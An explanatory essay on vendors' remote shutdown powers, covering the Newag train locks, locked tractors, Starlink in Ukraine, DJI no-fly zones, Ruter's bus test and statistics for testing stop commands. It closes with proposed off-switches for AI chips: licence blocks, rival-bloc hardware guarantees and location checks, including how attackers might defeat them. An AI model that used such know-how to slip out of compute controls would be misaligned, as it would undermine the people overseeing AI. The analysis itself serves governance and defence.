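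Prosecutors in Kraków are investigating whether somebody deceived the users of several dozen Newag trains and caused them financial loss, according to Bilewicz (2024), a letter from the acting national prosecutor. He cites provisions on fraud and sabotage of computer data. A year later the justice ministry said in Myrcha (2025) that finding who introduced the locks was one of the investigation's most important aims, and that the evidence so far did not justify treating the case as endangering the public. Prosecutors planned to ask a scientific institution how the trains were built and when the software went into use, which could narrow the list of suspects considerably.

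In May 2025 the infrastructure ministry refused to take a position while the investigation continued (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). That appears to be the latest official statement. As of early December 2026, no charges or final judgment seem to be public.

Newag filed the civil case in Warsaw against SPS and the researchers, seeking almost six million złoty (about €1.4 million). At the first hearing, on August 28, 2024, the judge refused Newag's request to close the trial to the public. Krechetov and Savenkova report in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the downtime, and that the competition authorities had taken up the case after all.

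The suit depends partly on a ruling by the EU's highest court, C-13/20, which lets the lawful purchaser of a program decompile it to correct errors, including by disabling a function that interferes with its operation. Newag argues that the researchers corrected no error but only changed a saved value, and so had no need to decompile anything. Woźniak compares this to saying that a mechanic who tightened one screw had no need to understand the engine. The comparison is apt because the researchers could not have known which value to change without reading the program. If the court accepts Newag's argument, an owner will have the right to decompile software to fix a mistake, but perhaps not to remove a deliberate lock.

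Newag also argues that neither the railway nor SPS was a lawful holder of the software, because the railway had never obtained a licence to use the control system. Taken literally, that means the railway had been driving the trains since 2017 on software it had no right to run. But according to Newag's accounts for 2025 (Newag, 2026), the price of a vehicle usually includes a licence to use its software, though individual contracts can vary considerably. Presumably the railway could run the software but had no right to hand it to a workshop, which is a narrower and more plausible claim.

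Waiting for an answer is harder on some parties than on others. The sum in dispute could ruin three individuals and a repair shop, but it is less than 2 percent of the 375 million złoty that Newag took in during the first quarter of 2025. In its report for that quarter, Newag (2025) mentions two old disputes over land and says there were no other material proceedings, so the company apparently doesn't consider the suit material.

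### The tractors taken from Melitopol

The best-known example in favor of a vendor's lock comes from the war in Ukraine. In the spring of 2022, Russian troops emptied a John Deere dealership in the occupied city of Melitopol. CNN reported that they took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million and trucked some more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the combine harvesters wouldn't start because somebody had locked them remotely. CNN's source was a local businessman who did not want to be named. It isn't publicly clear whether the dealer or the manufacturer sent the command.

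The lock did what the owner wanted without stopping anyone with a right to the machines from using them, but it did not bring the machines back. The thieves could still sell the parts, and CNN's source said they had found people in Russia who were trying to get around the lock.

The writer Cory Doctorow drew a different lesson at the time, that a company able to disable a tractor in Chechnya can also disable one in Iowa. A farmer whose combine stops for a week during harvest may lose the crop. The success in Melitopol is no evidence about that risk, because the person affected there was a thief. It shows that remote shutdown works, which is what worried Doctorow.

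### Starlink in the war in Ukraine

Elon Musk's company SpaceX decides which terminals can connect to Starlink, its satellite internet service, and in which areas. The Ukrainian army came to depend on Starlink within weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion.

In September 2022 Ukraine tried to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with sea drones guided by Starlink. The drones lost their connection near the coast. In his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage there. He later corrected this, saying that coverage had never been on, though the Ukrainians had thought it was, and that Musk had refused their urgent request to extend it.

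Musk defended the refusal by saying that SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war. He has also said that American sanctions prohibited service in Crimea. These are serious reasons, because a private company that helps sink a warship may be held responsible, and a democracy normally leaves such decisions to its government.

The Ukrainians had planned an attack without knowing where their equipment would work, and it made little difference to them whether SpaceX had switched off service in the area or had never switched it on. Their only way to appeal was to contact Musk and his staff, and if he was wrong, Ukrainian sailors and soldiers would suffer the consequences.

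A second episode, if it happened as reported, was worse because the vendor withdrew a service that soldiers were using at the time. In July 2025 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported that Musk had told staff to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. The report said that at least a hundred terminals lost service and troops lost contact with each other. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

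The 2026 measures, by contrast, began when Ukraine's defense ministry asked SpaceX for help after Ukraine found Starlink terminals on Russian attack drones. SpaceX first cut off terminals in Ukraine that were moving too fast to be on the ground. In February it limited service there to terminals on a list that the Ukrainian government maintains. Civilians, companies and army units each had a way to register their terminals.

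Ukrainian officials said the change badly disrupted Russian communications at the front. It also cut off some Ukrainian units that hadn't registered their terminals in time, and officials warned that Russia was trying to get around the rule by finding Ukrainians willing to register terminals for it. Unlike in 2022, an elected government set and announced the rule, and units cut off by mistake knew where to go for help.

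SpaceX still runs the satellites, however. It could ignore the list tomorrow, and Ukraine would have no technical means of preventing that.

### DJI gives up its no-fly zones

For about a decade, the Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, programmed its drones not to take off or fly near places such as major airports. It tightened these restrictions after one of its drones crashed on the White House lawn in 2015. A pilot with official permission to fly in a blocked area could ask DJI to unlock it.

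In January 2025 DJI replaced its restricted zones in the United States with maps from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot who enters a controlled area now gets a warning that they can dismiss. DJI had already made a similar change in much of Europe. It argued that the law makes the pilot responsible for a flight, so the pilot should make the final decision, and that the FAA had never required manufacturers to block anyone.

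Operators have a strong case here too. DJI's zones did not always match the official ones, and a fire department or surveyor with every necessary permit might have to wait for a private company to approve a flight.

Only a few days before the change, a privately flown drone had torn a hole in the wing of an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticized the change and said there was good evidence that geofencing had made flying safer.

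Since DJI gave up its veto over flights, a wrong decision can kill the crew of an aircraft, whereas before it usually prevented a drone pilot from flying. The crew have no more influence over the pilot than over DJI. DJI alone decided to introduce the old zones and later to remove them, and airports that had relied on them could not appeal against the removal.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who set the rule | Who knew of it | Who could appeal | Who bore the harm of a wrong decision |
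|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impuls trains | Unknown; Newag denies it | Not the railways | Nobody, since no one admits to the rule | Railways, passengers and the workshop |
| Melitopol tractors | The dealer or John Deere | The dealer, and the thieves once the machines wouldn't start | The owner had no reason to | None reported; a farmer, if the lock hit the wrong machine |
| Starlink near Crimea, 2022 | SpaceX, which also cites US sanctions | Ukraine's planners apparently did not | Ukraine, by contacting the company informally | Ukrainian forces |
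| Starlink list, 2026 | Ukraine's government, with SpaceX | Everyone | Owners, by registering | Ukrainian users who registered late |
| DJI zones before 2025 | DJI | Pilots | Pilots, by asking DJI | Mostly pilots with a valid permit |
| DJI warnings since 2025 | The FAA draws the map, the pilot decides | Pilots | Not needed, because pilots can dismiss the warning | People in other aircraft and on the ground |

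### Should the vendor hold this power?

A vendor can point out that the person in possession of a machine isn't always the one who should decide. If SpaceX had to serve whoever held a terminal, it would have had to keep guiding Russian drones. The Melitopol thieves and a reckless pilot beside a runway also had possession of the machines involved.

Newag argues that control software protects passengers and that anyone who tampers with it puts them at risk. It accuses SPS of fitting wheels and brake discs that did not match the trains' documentation, and says a court confirmed the fault in the discs. If these claims are true, a manufacturer has good reason to worry about who services its trains.

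That argument could justify a lock that checks whether the right brake disc is fitted, alerts the driver to the fault and notifies the regulator, but not the locks that Dragon Sector described. A geofence around a workshop depends on who might have done the repair, not on how well they did it, and a lock that opens by itself on December 1 doesn't protect anyone. Newag also can't defend the locks as safety measures, since it says they aren't its own.

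Operators reply that they are responsible for the service and bear the consequences when it fails, while the vendor often has its own interests. Newag, for example, was competing with SPS for maintenance work, and Deye's inverters stopped over what looked like a sales dispute. A hidden rule makes this worse, because the operator mistakes the shutdown for a breakdown and pays for repairs. The Polish railway didn't know that anyone had decided to stop its trains, so it could hardly object.

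On this evidence, a vendor's claim to stop a machine remotely is strongest when it acts for the rightful owner or when a public authority has set a rule to protect other people, and weakest when the vendor profits from the stop. A vendor also shouldn't keep a veto over who repairs a machine after selling it.

### Law, contract and shared control

The law can punish a vendor that abuses a lock, but enforcement in Poland has been slow. Prosecutors took on the Newag case in 2023 and were still trying to identify who wrote the code two years later. The digital affairs ministry told parliament that no law at the time allowed it to order dangerous equipment out of use. It planned to create that power for equipment from suppliers that threaten national security. Such a power might be easier to apply to a foreign inverter maker than to a domestic company in a dispute over repairs.

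A buyer can get protection sooner through a contract, by insisting on its terms before paying. Newag says its customers draft their own contracts and that it has little influence over anything but the price. If that is right, railways could have demanded access to the software from the start, and the white paper's criticism of Koleje Dolnośląskie for not doing so has some merit. Some buyers have learned from this. A tender notice in the EU's procurement journal, TED (2026), requires the supplier to hand over administrator credentials for the vehicles' systems so the buyer can repair, service and modify them itself.

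Such a clause would have let the railway's workshop look for the locks without first asking Newag. But it would not stop anyone from adding a lock, and only buyers with some bargaining power can negotiate one. A farmer buying one tractor signs whatever the dealer offers. Ukraine also had little bargaining power in 2022, when donors and SpaceX itself were paying for much of its Starlink service. In 2023 the US Defense Department contracted for part of that service, on terms it has not published.

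Customers could also punish a vendor by buying elsewhere, but Newag shows little sign of having lost business this way. Its profit before tax nearly tripled to 432 million złoty in 2025. Some of that profit came from orders placed before the scandal became widely known in 2023, but the company also won contracts for more than 90 electric locomotives in 2024. Railways may have few manufacturers to choose from, and may not believe the accusation.

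Sharing control is the most direct limit because it can prevent a stop rather than compensate for it. Requiring the operator's signature on stop commands would not have helped with the Impuls trains, because nobody sent a command. The operator would have to approve every condition in the software that can keep the machine from running. When such a condition takes effect, the machine should display what it is and who is responsible for it. That display alone would have saved SPS months of looking for a broken part.

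Somebody also has to decide whether the machine runs while the vendor and the operator argue. If it stays off, the vendor can win most disputes by waiting, because the operator loses money every day, but if it stays on, a thief can keep harvesting until a court rules. The default should depend on who wants the machine stopped and why. When the registered owner reports a theft, it should stay off. When the vendor wants to stop it over an unpaid bill, an expired licence or an unapproved repair, it should keep running until somebody other than the vendor has heard both sides. The hardest case is a machine that endangers other people. The vendor should be able to stop it before any hearing, but should have to justify the decision to a regulator within days and pay for the downtime if the decision was wrong.

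## Whether a buyer can find out what the vendor can switch off

A buyer can only negotiate over a stop function it knows about. The Polish railway learned of the locks in its trains only after the trains had stopped. Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and neighboring Akershus, checked its buses for a stop function while they were still running.

### Two buses inside a mountain

Ruter took two electric buses, a brand-new Yutong from China and a three-year-old VDL from the Netherlands, into a mine at Sandvika, near Oslo. The rock there keeps out radio signals, so the testers could be fairly sure that any signal they picked up came from the bus. A photo caption in Newsday dates the test to August 14, 2025. Specialists from the telecom company Telenor and the University of South-Eastern Norway helped, according to Bus-News.

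Ruter published the results in late October in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates, and Ruter said such buses were therefore "not that interesting". This judgment was a little hasty, because the Polish trains that were locked couldn't receive over-the-air updates either.

The Yutong bus received updates over the air. Its manufacturer could access the control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, using a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

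That conclusion is narrower than many of the headlines. Ruter had found a way Yutong could stop a bus, but it did not report a hidden switch or that anybody had ever stopped a bus this way. Yutong would still have to write software that cuts the power, and the bus would have to accept it. Neither step sounds difficult for the company that built the bus, but Ruter wrote "in theory" because nobody reported taking them.

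The comparison also can't show that Chinese buses are riskier than European ones, because the two buses differed in age as well as origin. Newer European models have the same kind of connection. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* gives the new Mercedes eIntouro as an example.

Ruter also mentioned briefly that experts had found flaws in an update platform Yutong uses, and that the platform's provider has since fixed them. Ruter doesn't say what the flaws allowed, so it's unclear whether someone other than Yutong could have used the same route.

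The testers also wanted to know whether the buses' cameras could be used for spying. Ruter first said that the cameras were not connected to the internet. In June 2026, Ruter's *How we work with preparedness and security* said that the cameras do send images over the internet, through a retrofitted system, but only to the companies that operate the buses. Perhaps the first statement covered only the buses' original equipment. Even so, a careful test had led to a public statement that was wrong about the buses in service.

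### One connection to guard

Ruter considered the Yutong easy to protect. The bus's systems are not closely integrated, and the functions it needs to run can be reached from outside by only one route. Removing the SIM card closes that route. If the bus also had a second modem, a Wi-Fi link at the depot or a data line in the charging cable, Ruter would have to find and block every one.

Yutong's British dealer, Pelican, says that unplugging the SIM card has no effect on how the bus drives, according to routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025). A buyer should test that claim over several weeks, because a bus whose permission to run expires would drive normally after the card was removed, then stop days or weeks later, much as the Porsches in Russia did.

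Removing the card also ends remote diagnosis and updates, including security fixes. Ruter chose to keep the connection, and by June 2026 it had introduced a way to monitor signals and delay them before they reach a bus.

The delay gives Ruter time to examine an update before it can do any harm. Ruter doesn't describe the inspection, but some steps are obvious. Its staff can see that an update is coming and how many buses it is meant for. They can ask Yutong what it changes, then install it on one bus and drive that bus for a week before releasing the update to the rest of Ruter's more than 100 Yutongs. Even if a faulty or hostile update is sent to every bus at once, it will then damage only the test bus.

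This works less well if the update is encrypted, because Ruter may then see its size and timing but not its contents. A trial on one bus also won't reveal software that behaves normally until a particular date.

Ruter expects the next generation of buses to be harder to isolate because their systems will be more closely integrated. If one computer handles driver assistance, the battery and the internet connection, a barrier can't cut off the vendor as cleanly. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* reports that Norway's transport ministry has proposed guidance for buyers that covers overreliance on one supplier and suppliers' security ties, and took comments until November 19, 2026.

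### Do Yutong and Ruter contradict each other?

Yutong justified its "technically impossible" reply by saying that the T-Box, which links the bus to the mobile network, has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said that updates affect only comfort, the interface and diagnostics.

Much of this is compatible with what Ruter found. Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) reports that Ruter also says nobody can drive the bus remotely. Yutong's list of unconnected systems leaves out the battery and power supply, the two that Ruter named. A bus that loses its power supply stops, even if nobody can control its brakes remotely.

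The two companies do disagree about updates. Yutong says updates can affect only comfort, the interface and diagnostics, which would rule out the battery controls, but Ruter says the manufacturer can reach those controls. Ruter is more believable because it examined a bus and Yutong has sales to protect. But Ruter has published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how it traced the route to the battery controls. Yutong could settle much of the disagreement by letting an independent laboratory follow the wiring from the T-Box to the battery controller.

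### What the British government found

Newspaper reports in January 2026 made public the British conclusion that Yutong's buses could be disabled remotely. Chapman (2026), in *HUNDREDS of British buses have Chinese 'kill switch'*, attributed the conclusion to officials at the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Transport. However, Chapman wrongly credited the phrase "technically impossible" to Norway's investigation instead of Yutong.

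RSIS dates the end of the British investigation to January 3, but ministers continued to describe it as unfinished. On January 8 Lord Hendy, a transport minister, told the House of Lords that the government was looking into the reports from Norway, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). In late March the department said it would be wrong to disclose anything before it had updated Parliament's Transport Committee, according to Parallel Parliament's *Buses* (2026). The newspaper reports in January were therefore based on a leak, with no published method, and they add only a little to Ruter's evidence.

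Heidi Alexander, the Transport Secretary, gave the official answer in the *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026), which she sent on May 22 and the Transport Committee published on June 3. According to extracts published by Beyond the Vote (2026), she wrote that just over 600 Yutong buses were running in England, about 2 percent of all buses. They make up about 12 percent of the 5,000 electric buses, which is the more useful figure because the fleet is going electric.

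Alexander thought the risk was being managed. The Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicle types, had assessed how Yutong updates its British buses and found that the procedure met the government's security expectations, which require updates to be installed in a workshop or garage, not remotely.

The letter and the January leak can both be right. The leak concerned what the manufacturer could do through the connection, while Alexander described how updates are supposed to be done. A rule that updates be done in a workshop protects against careless updates and against outsiders who need a mechanic's cooperation. It would not stop a manufacturer that had decided to disable buses, unless the buses refuse remote updates.

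Pelican, the dealer, has not made clear whether British buses would reject a remote update. It told routeone that over-the-air updates are not available on British vehicles, under a procedure it introduced in 2025. It also told operators unhappy with the over-the-air function that they can unplug the SIM card. The card may now carry only data about the bus, or it may still be able to deliver software. Somebody would have to send a British bus a remote update to find out.

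Alexander also pointed to two United Nations regulations that Britain has adopted, 155 on vehicle cybersecurity and 156 on software updates. *Maintenance, Performance Optimisation and Control Deactivations of Electric Public Bus Fleets* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Transport, explains that the regulations require updates to be authenticated, traceable and recoverable. Authentication blocks updates from impostors, but an update from Yutong itself would pass. According to Pelican, every Yutong sold in Europe complies with both regulations, which presumably includes the one in the mine.

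### Buyers who asked instead of testing

Few bus companies have the facilities or security researchers to test a bus themselves, so most ask the vendor. Movia, which runs public transport in and around Copenhagen, had the consultancy EY assess the risk. EY reported in September 2026 that it had found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others, and gave Yutong a perfect score for documentation on software updates, according to EconoTimes. But EY used questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses.

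A company that tells newspapers a remote stop is impossible will presumably write the same in a questionnaire, so the score is not evidence against Ruter's finding. Written answers are still useful because a buyer can hold the vendor to them later. Movia now wants clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and security incident reporting.

When Canberra's transport operator asked its Yutong distributor, the distributor replied that the IC12E, the model in the European reports, is not sold in Australia, and that over-the-air updates had never been enabled on Canberra's buses (*ACT Legislative Assembly's Sovereign control of Yutong buses*, 2025). Results from Oslo therefore may not apply in Canberra, or vice versa. But a disabled function may still be in the software, so a buyer should also ask who could enable it.

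Manufacturers assured Singapore's transport authority that they could not send commands to the country's electric buses, and the authority said it would commission independent technical assessments to verify this. Until it finds a safe way to use over-the-air updates, the authority checks the purpose of every update before staff install it by cable.

### Why a clean test can't prove that no switch exists

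The testers in the mine needed to find only one route to the battery controls, but to prove that none existed they would have had to rule out every circuit, program and combination of conditions. Experts at Eindhoven University of Technology told the university's news site that complete certainty is virtually impossible because the chips are so complex (*Cursor's Kill switches*). Jan Friso Groote, a computer scientist there, described hardware that waits for a particular code and a built-in clock that shuts a device down after a set time.

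Trying every code isn't practical. A 64-bit code has about 18 billion billion possible values, so trying a million a second would take more than 500,000 years. Tests can also miss a shutdown that depends on the date or the location. A test in August would have found nothing wrong with the Polish train that locked itself only in late November and late December. A test at a mine would also have missed the geofences around the repair shops, because the train would not have been near any of them.

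Reading the software is a better way to find such conditions, and it is how the Polish researchers found theirs. But it requires access to the code, and the result applies only to the version they read, because any later update can add a lock. The buyer can at least record a fingerprint of the software it tested, which is a short number calculated from the whole program that changes if anyone alters the code. If the software on a bus has a different fingerprint, the earlier test doesn't apply to it.

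Physical separation is the only evidence against remote shutdown that a software update can't invalidate. If no wire or radio link connects the battery controller to anything with an outside connection, new software can't create one. An inspector can check this by tracing the wiring, but could easily miss a second, undocumented modem. Physical separation also doesn't rule out a date lock stored in the controller itself.

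A buyer should therefore expect a limited conclusion, such as "we found no route from the modem to the battery controls in this model with this software". That is much stronger evidence than a vendor's assurance, but it doesn't prove that the vendor can't stop the bus.

### How a vendor can test its own stop command

A vendor's claim that it *can* stop its machines is easier to check than a claim that it can't, because the vendor can demonstrate it. For example, the vendor of 10,000 stamping presses could pick 300 serial numbers at random. With each factory's consent and a worker watching each machine, it could send a real stop order through the same staff, server and key it would use in an emergency. It would then record whether each motor's current falls to zero and how long that takes.

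Say all 300 presses stop. If each press fails to obey with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of 300 successes in a row is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

For *p* = 1 percent this comes to about 0.049. A vendor with a true failure rate of 1 percent would see a perfect result less than one time in twenty, and a vendor with a higher failure rate would see one even less often. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.0099, so the vendor can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, the 95 percent upper limit after *n* trials without a failure is 3/*n*.

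| Trials | Presses that failed to stop | Failure rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Even the perfect result from 300 trials leaves room for nearly 100 of the 10,000 presses to keep running after a fleet-wide order.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred presses in one factory share an internet connection, so if the connection works for one press, it probably works for all of them, and the vendor has learned little about its other customers.

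The tested presses also have to be typical of all 10,000. Suppose 400 are offline, in cellars or behind a factory firewall, and the vendor replaces any press it can't reach with another from the list. It could get 300 successes out of 300 even though the real failure rate was at least 4 percent. The test therefore has to count a press that doesn't respond as a failure. Even then, a random sample gives little information about stolen presses, because thieves try to block the shutdown order.

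The success rate also depends on how long the vendor allows for a shutdown. If 280 of 300 presses stop within a minute, 15 more within a day, and five never, the rate is 93 percent after a minute and 98 percent after a day. A vendor that publishes only the second number hides the slow shutdowns, which a customer with a dangerous defect would want to know about. The clock should start when somebody decides to stop the press, since finding the serial number and getting approval may take longer than sending the message.

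The vendor should also test for false stops by sending orders that the receiver ought to reject, such as one with an old counter, and checking that no press stops.

Stopping 300 presses one at a time doesn't show that the server can stop 10,000 at once. Waymo's remote staff, for example, could handle ordinary requests for help but fell behind when hundreds of cars sent them during the power cut. The vendor can't halt every factory for a drill, but it can send the whole fleet a practice order, which each press checks and acknowledges without opening its relay. This tests every step before the relays, which the 300 individual stops test. A bug could make a practice order stop the presses, so the vendor should send the first one to a small batch.

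Updates also make old trials less relevant. A vendor that tests the shutdown button 25 times a month has 300 trials by the end of the year, but if it replaced the receiver's software at the end of June, only 150 of them cover the new version. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 2 percent instead of 1. Small tests throughout the year are still better than one large test in January, because they reveal a faulty update within weeks.

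Every trial should end with the press running again. The vendor should time the release as carefully as the stop, and release some presses with the network cable unplugged, since a false stop may happen when the vendor's servers are down. If ten of the 300 presses won't restart, it is better to find out with a technician beside each one than after a mistaken stop order to the whole fleet.

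## Off-switches in AI chips

A vendor can test a stop command on machines whose owners cooperate, but a thief can block the command. AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, have the same problem. The United States restricts their sale to China, so buyers there have a reason to get them from smugglers and hide them. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) points out that an "off" signal won't reliably reach a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. Petrie therefore proposes chips that stop unless somebody keeps giving them permission to run.

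Besides theft and smuggling, he worries that the dangers of AI could change quickly, for example if a company found that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems capable of making biological weapons. Governments might then want to stop legally bought chips, and they would need much more power to do that than to disable stolen ones.

### How a chip gets permission

Petrie's chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each one works independently:

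1. The block makes a random number and sends it to an authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the authorizer approves, it signs a licence for that number with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block permits. At zero, the block halts the part of the chip it controls.

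A chip's permission to run can expire after a set amount of work instead of a set time, so the chip doesn't need a clock that its owner could set back. If the chip runs at half speed, the permission lasts twice as long.

The random number keeps an owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie imagines a million chips with a thousand blocks each, where every block renews its licence twice a day for five years. That would take about 3.65 trillion licences, but the random numbers are so long that the chance of a new one matching any of the earlier ones is about one in 10²⁶.

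Each block controls a small operation that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right. If a few blocks halt, the chip gives wrong answers.

The allowance starts at zero every time the chip powers on. This helps against theft, because a thief has to unplug a chip to carry it away, and it then needs a new licence. But an honest owner also needs a new licence after a power cut. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a data center can keep working while its connection is down, but a power cut erases any time left on them. If a storm took out both the power and the connection, the data center would stay down until it reached the authorizer some other way. Petrie's emergency plans include satellite links and carrying the numbers and licences by hand on storage devices.

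One variant of the design replaces the random number with the block's identity and a counter in permanent memory, because random number generators are hard to verify. This might help because the authorizer could predict the next number and sign a spare licence in advance. The data center could keep the licence in a safe, though a thief who opened the safe could steal it.

### What the blocks cost

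Most of a block's circuitry checks signatures. That takes about 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each, and Petrie puts the whole block at about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip.

Time is a bigger drawback than space. New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace the chips already in use, which would never have the blocks. Petrie earlier proposed a version that could be deployed sooner because it uses security hardware already in chips, but he thinks a skilled attacker with physical access could defeat it by breaching a single point.

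### Which failure the redundancy prevents

An attacker usually has to succeed only once to get past a computer's defenses, but under Petrie's design, an attacker who wants to use a stolen chip has to defeat thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits around them. He designed it mainly to stop a secret project that has a billion dollars and aims to unlock 10,000 or more chips, and he treats a hostile state as a harder case. He would also mix several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography, so that no single discovery unlocks the whole chip.

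All of this makes a missed stop less likely. It also makes a false stop more likely, just as a press with two channels stops by mistake more often when either can stop it. Suppose each block wrongly locks with probability one in a million a year, independently of the others, and one locked block is enough to spoil the chip. A chip with 10,000 blocks then fails with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01.

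About 1 percent of chips would stop each year. A data center with 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 a year, or three a day, which it could cover with spares. Using 1,000 blocks per chip would cut the loss to a tenth, and an attack would still take a lot of work. The designer could also let the chip work around a few locked blocks, but then an attacker could leave that many blocks untouched.

The 1 percent covers only random faults. A design mistake would be in every chip of the model. If it made the blocks reject valid licences after a certain number of renewals, for example, the chips might all stop within weeks of each other, and no update could repair the circuits. Mixing several kinds of block increases this risk, because a mistake in any one kind would be enough to stop the chips.

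Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate use. He would handle them the way chip designers already handle flaws in other ready-made components they buy. Those methods work well, but designers would have to apply them more strictly to a component whose purpose is to halt the chip.

### Who holds the keys

However many blocks a chip has, they all depend on the same authorizers. Petrie leaves open who they should be, and mentions national regulators or a group of countries with an agreement. The authorizers could stop every chip by refusing to sign, without sending a command.

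Losing the keys would be worse. Petrie notes that if an attacker destroyed every key that can sign licences, the chips would never work again, because the matching public keys are part of the circuits and cannot be replaced. He proposes keeping encrypted backups in several distant places, storing and using the keys in certified tamper-resistant hardware, and strictly controlling who can enter those places.

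He also has to prevent theft of the keys, because a thief could sign unlimited licences. More backups make that harder, since each copy is one more thing to steal. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips. If there are *n* parties and any *k* of them can approve a licence, a thief needs *k* keys, while the loss or refusal of

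*n* − *k* + 1

keys stops every chip.

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Lost or withheld keys that stop every chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Governments that don't trust each other might be drawn to the arrangement in the last row, because nobody could license a chip without the consent of every one of them. It would also let each of them shut down everyone else's data centers.

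### Chips that rival countries could share

That problem is central to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee is a second processor, sealed in with the AI chip, that can prove to outsiders what the chip has done and restrict what it does next. Countries could use it to check whether a rival was keeping to an agreement on AI development.

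A country would have to be sure that its rival had not hidden a back door in the security processor. One solution is to use two security processors, each designed and made by a different bloc. Everything passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ, so neither bloc can cheat through a back door in its own processor. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent.

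This design could cause more false stops. Either bloc could lock the devices by making its own processor's output differ from the other's, and a bug in either processor could lock them by accident.

Another idea is for each bloc to build the protection for the other's chips, so that both have a reason to make it strong. Aarne and Petrie find this promising for the sealed enclosure but doubt it would work for the processor, because one bloc could plant a flaw in the licence mechanism and later use it to restrict the other's chips. Europeans have the same fear about Chinese inverters.

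They propose taking a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and examining it thoroughly. If somebody had slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the probability of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

With 5,000 altered devices, the chance of detection would be over 99 percent. But sampling reveals only devices that differ from the approved design, so it would miss a flaw in the design itself, which every device would share. To catch such flaws, Aarne and Petrie rely on an international review in which the designers justify each choice. They don't think existing commercial designs are a safe shortcut, because chip companies skimp on security testing to get to market quickly and buyers are poorly equipped to notice.

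### Locking by distance

A chip's permission could also depend on where it is. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new number, the chip signs it with its own key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds must come from within

150 × *t* kilometers.

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away and can't be in mainland China. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. With satellite positioning, someone can fake a closer location by imitating the signals. The check assumes that the key is still inside the chip.

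A chip in the right place can still fail this test. If a busy network delays the reply to 30 milliseconds, the test shows only that the chip is within 4,500 kilometers of the server. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, but that doesn't help if a cable breaks or the server goes down.

How much such an error matters depends on what a failed check triggers. If it locks the chip, a broken cable could stop every data center that relies on that server. If it only triggers a report, someone has to follow up by phone. Much of the American debate about chip security is over which of these Congress intends.

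### Nvidia's objection

Petrie's design would need the support of the leading chip designers, and Nvidia, the largest, opposes kill switches of any kind. In August 2025, shortly after Chinese regulators questioned the company about alleged back doors in a chip it sold in China, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post that a hardware kill switch would be a permanent flaw that users could not control, and that hackers and hostile governments would exploit it. He also wrote that it would damage trust in American technology.

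Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993 and that had built-in government access to encrypted communications. Researchers soon found flaws in it, but the best-known one let users keep the encryption and block the government's access. That is closer to an off-switch failing to work than to the disaster Reber fears.

He is more convincing when he rejects the comparison with phones, because a phone's owner controls the remote lock, while a chip's owner would need permission from somebody else. He is also right that hardware flaws are hard to repair, and Petrie's built-in public keys are a good example. Petrie's design answers the part of his objection about secrecy, because its main version stores no secret on the chip and outsiders could inspect it, but it does not prevent the authorizers from misusing their power.

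Supporters of chip tracking reply that Nvidia is attacking something they haven't proposed. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes the company's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware," and says the group doesn't want any of these either. It wants companies to verify where their chips are.

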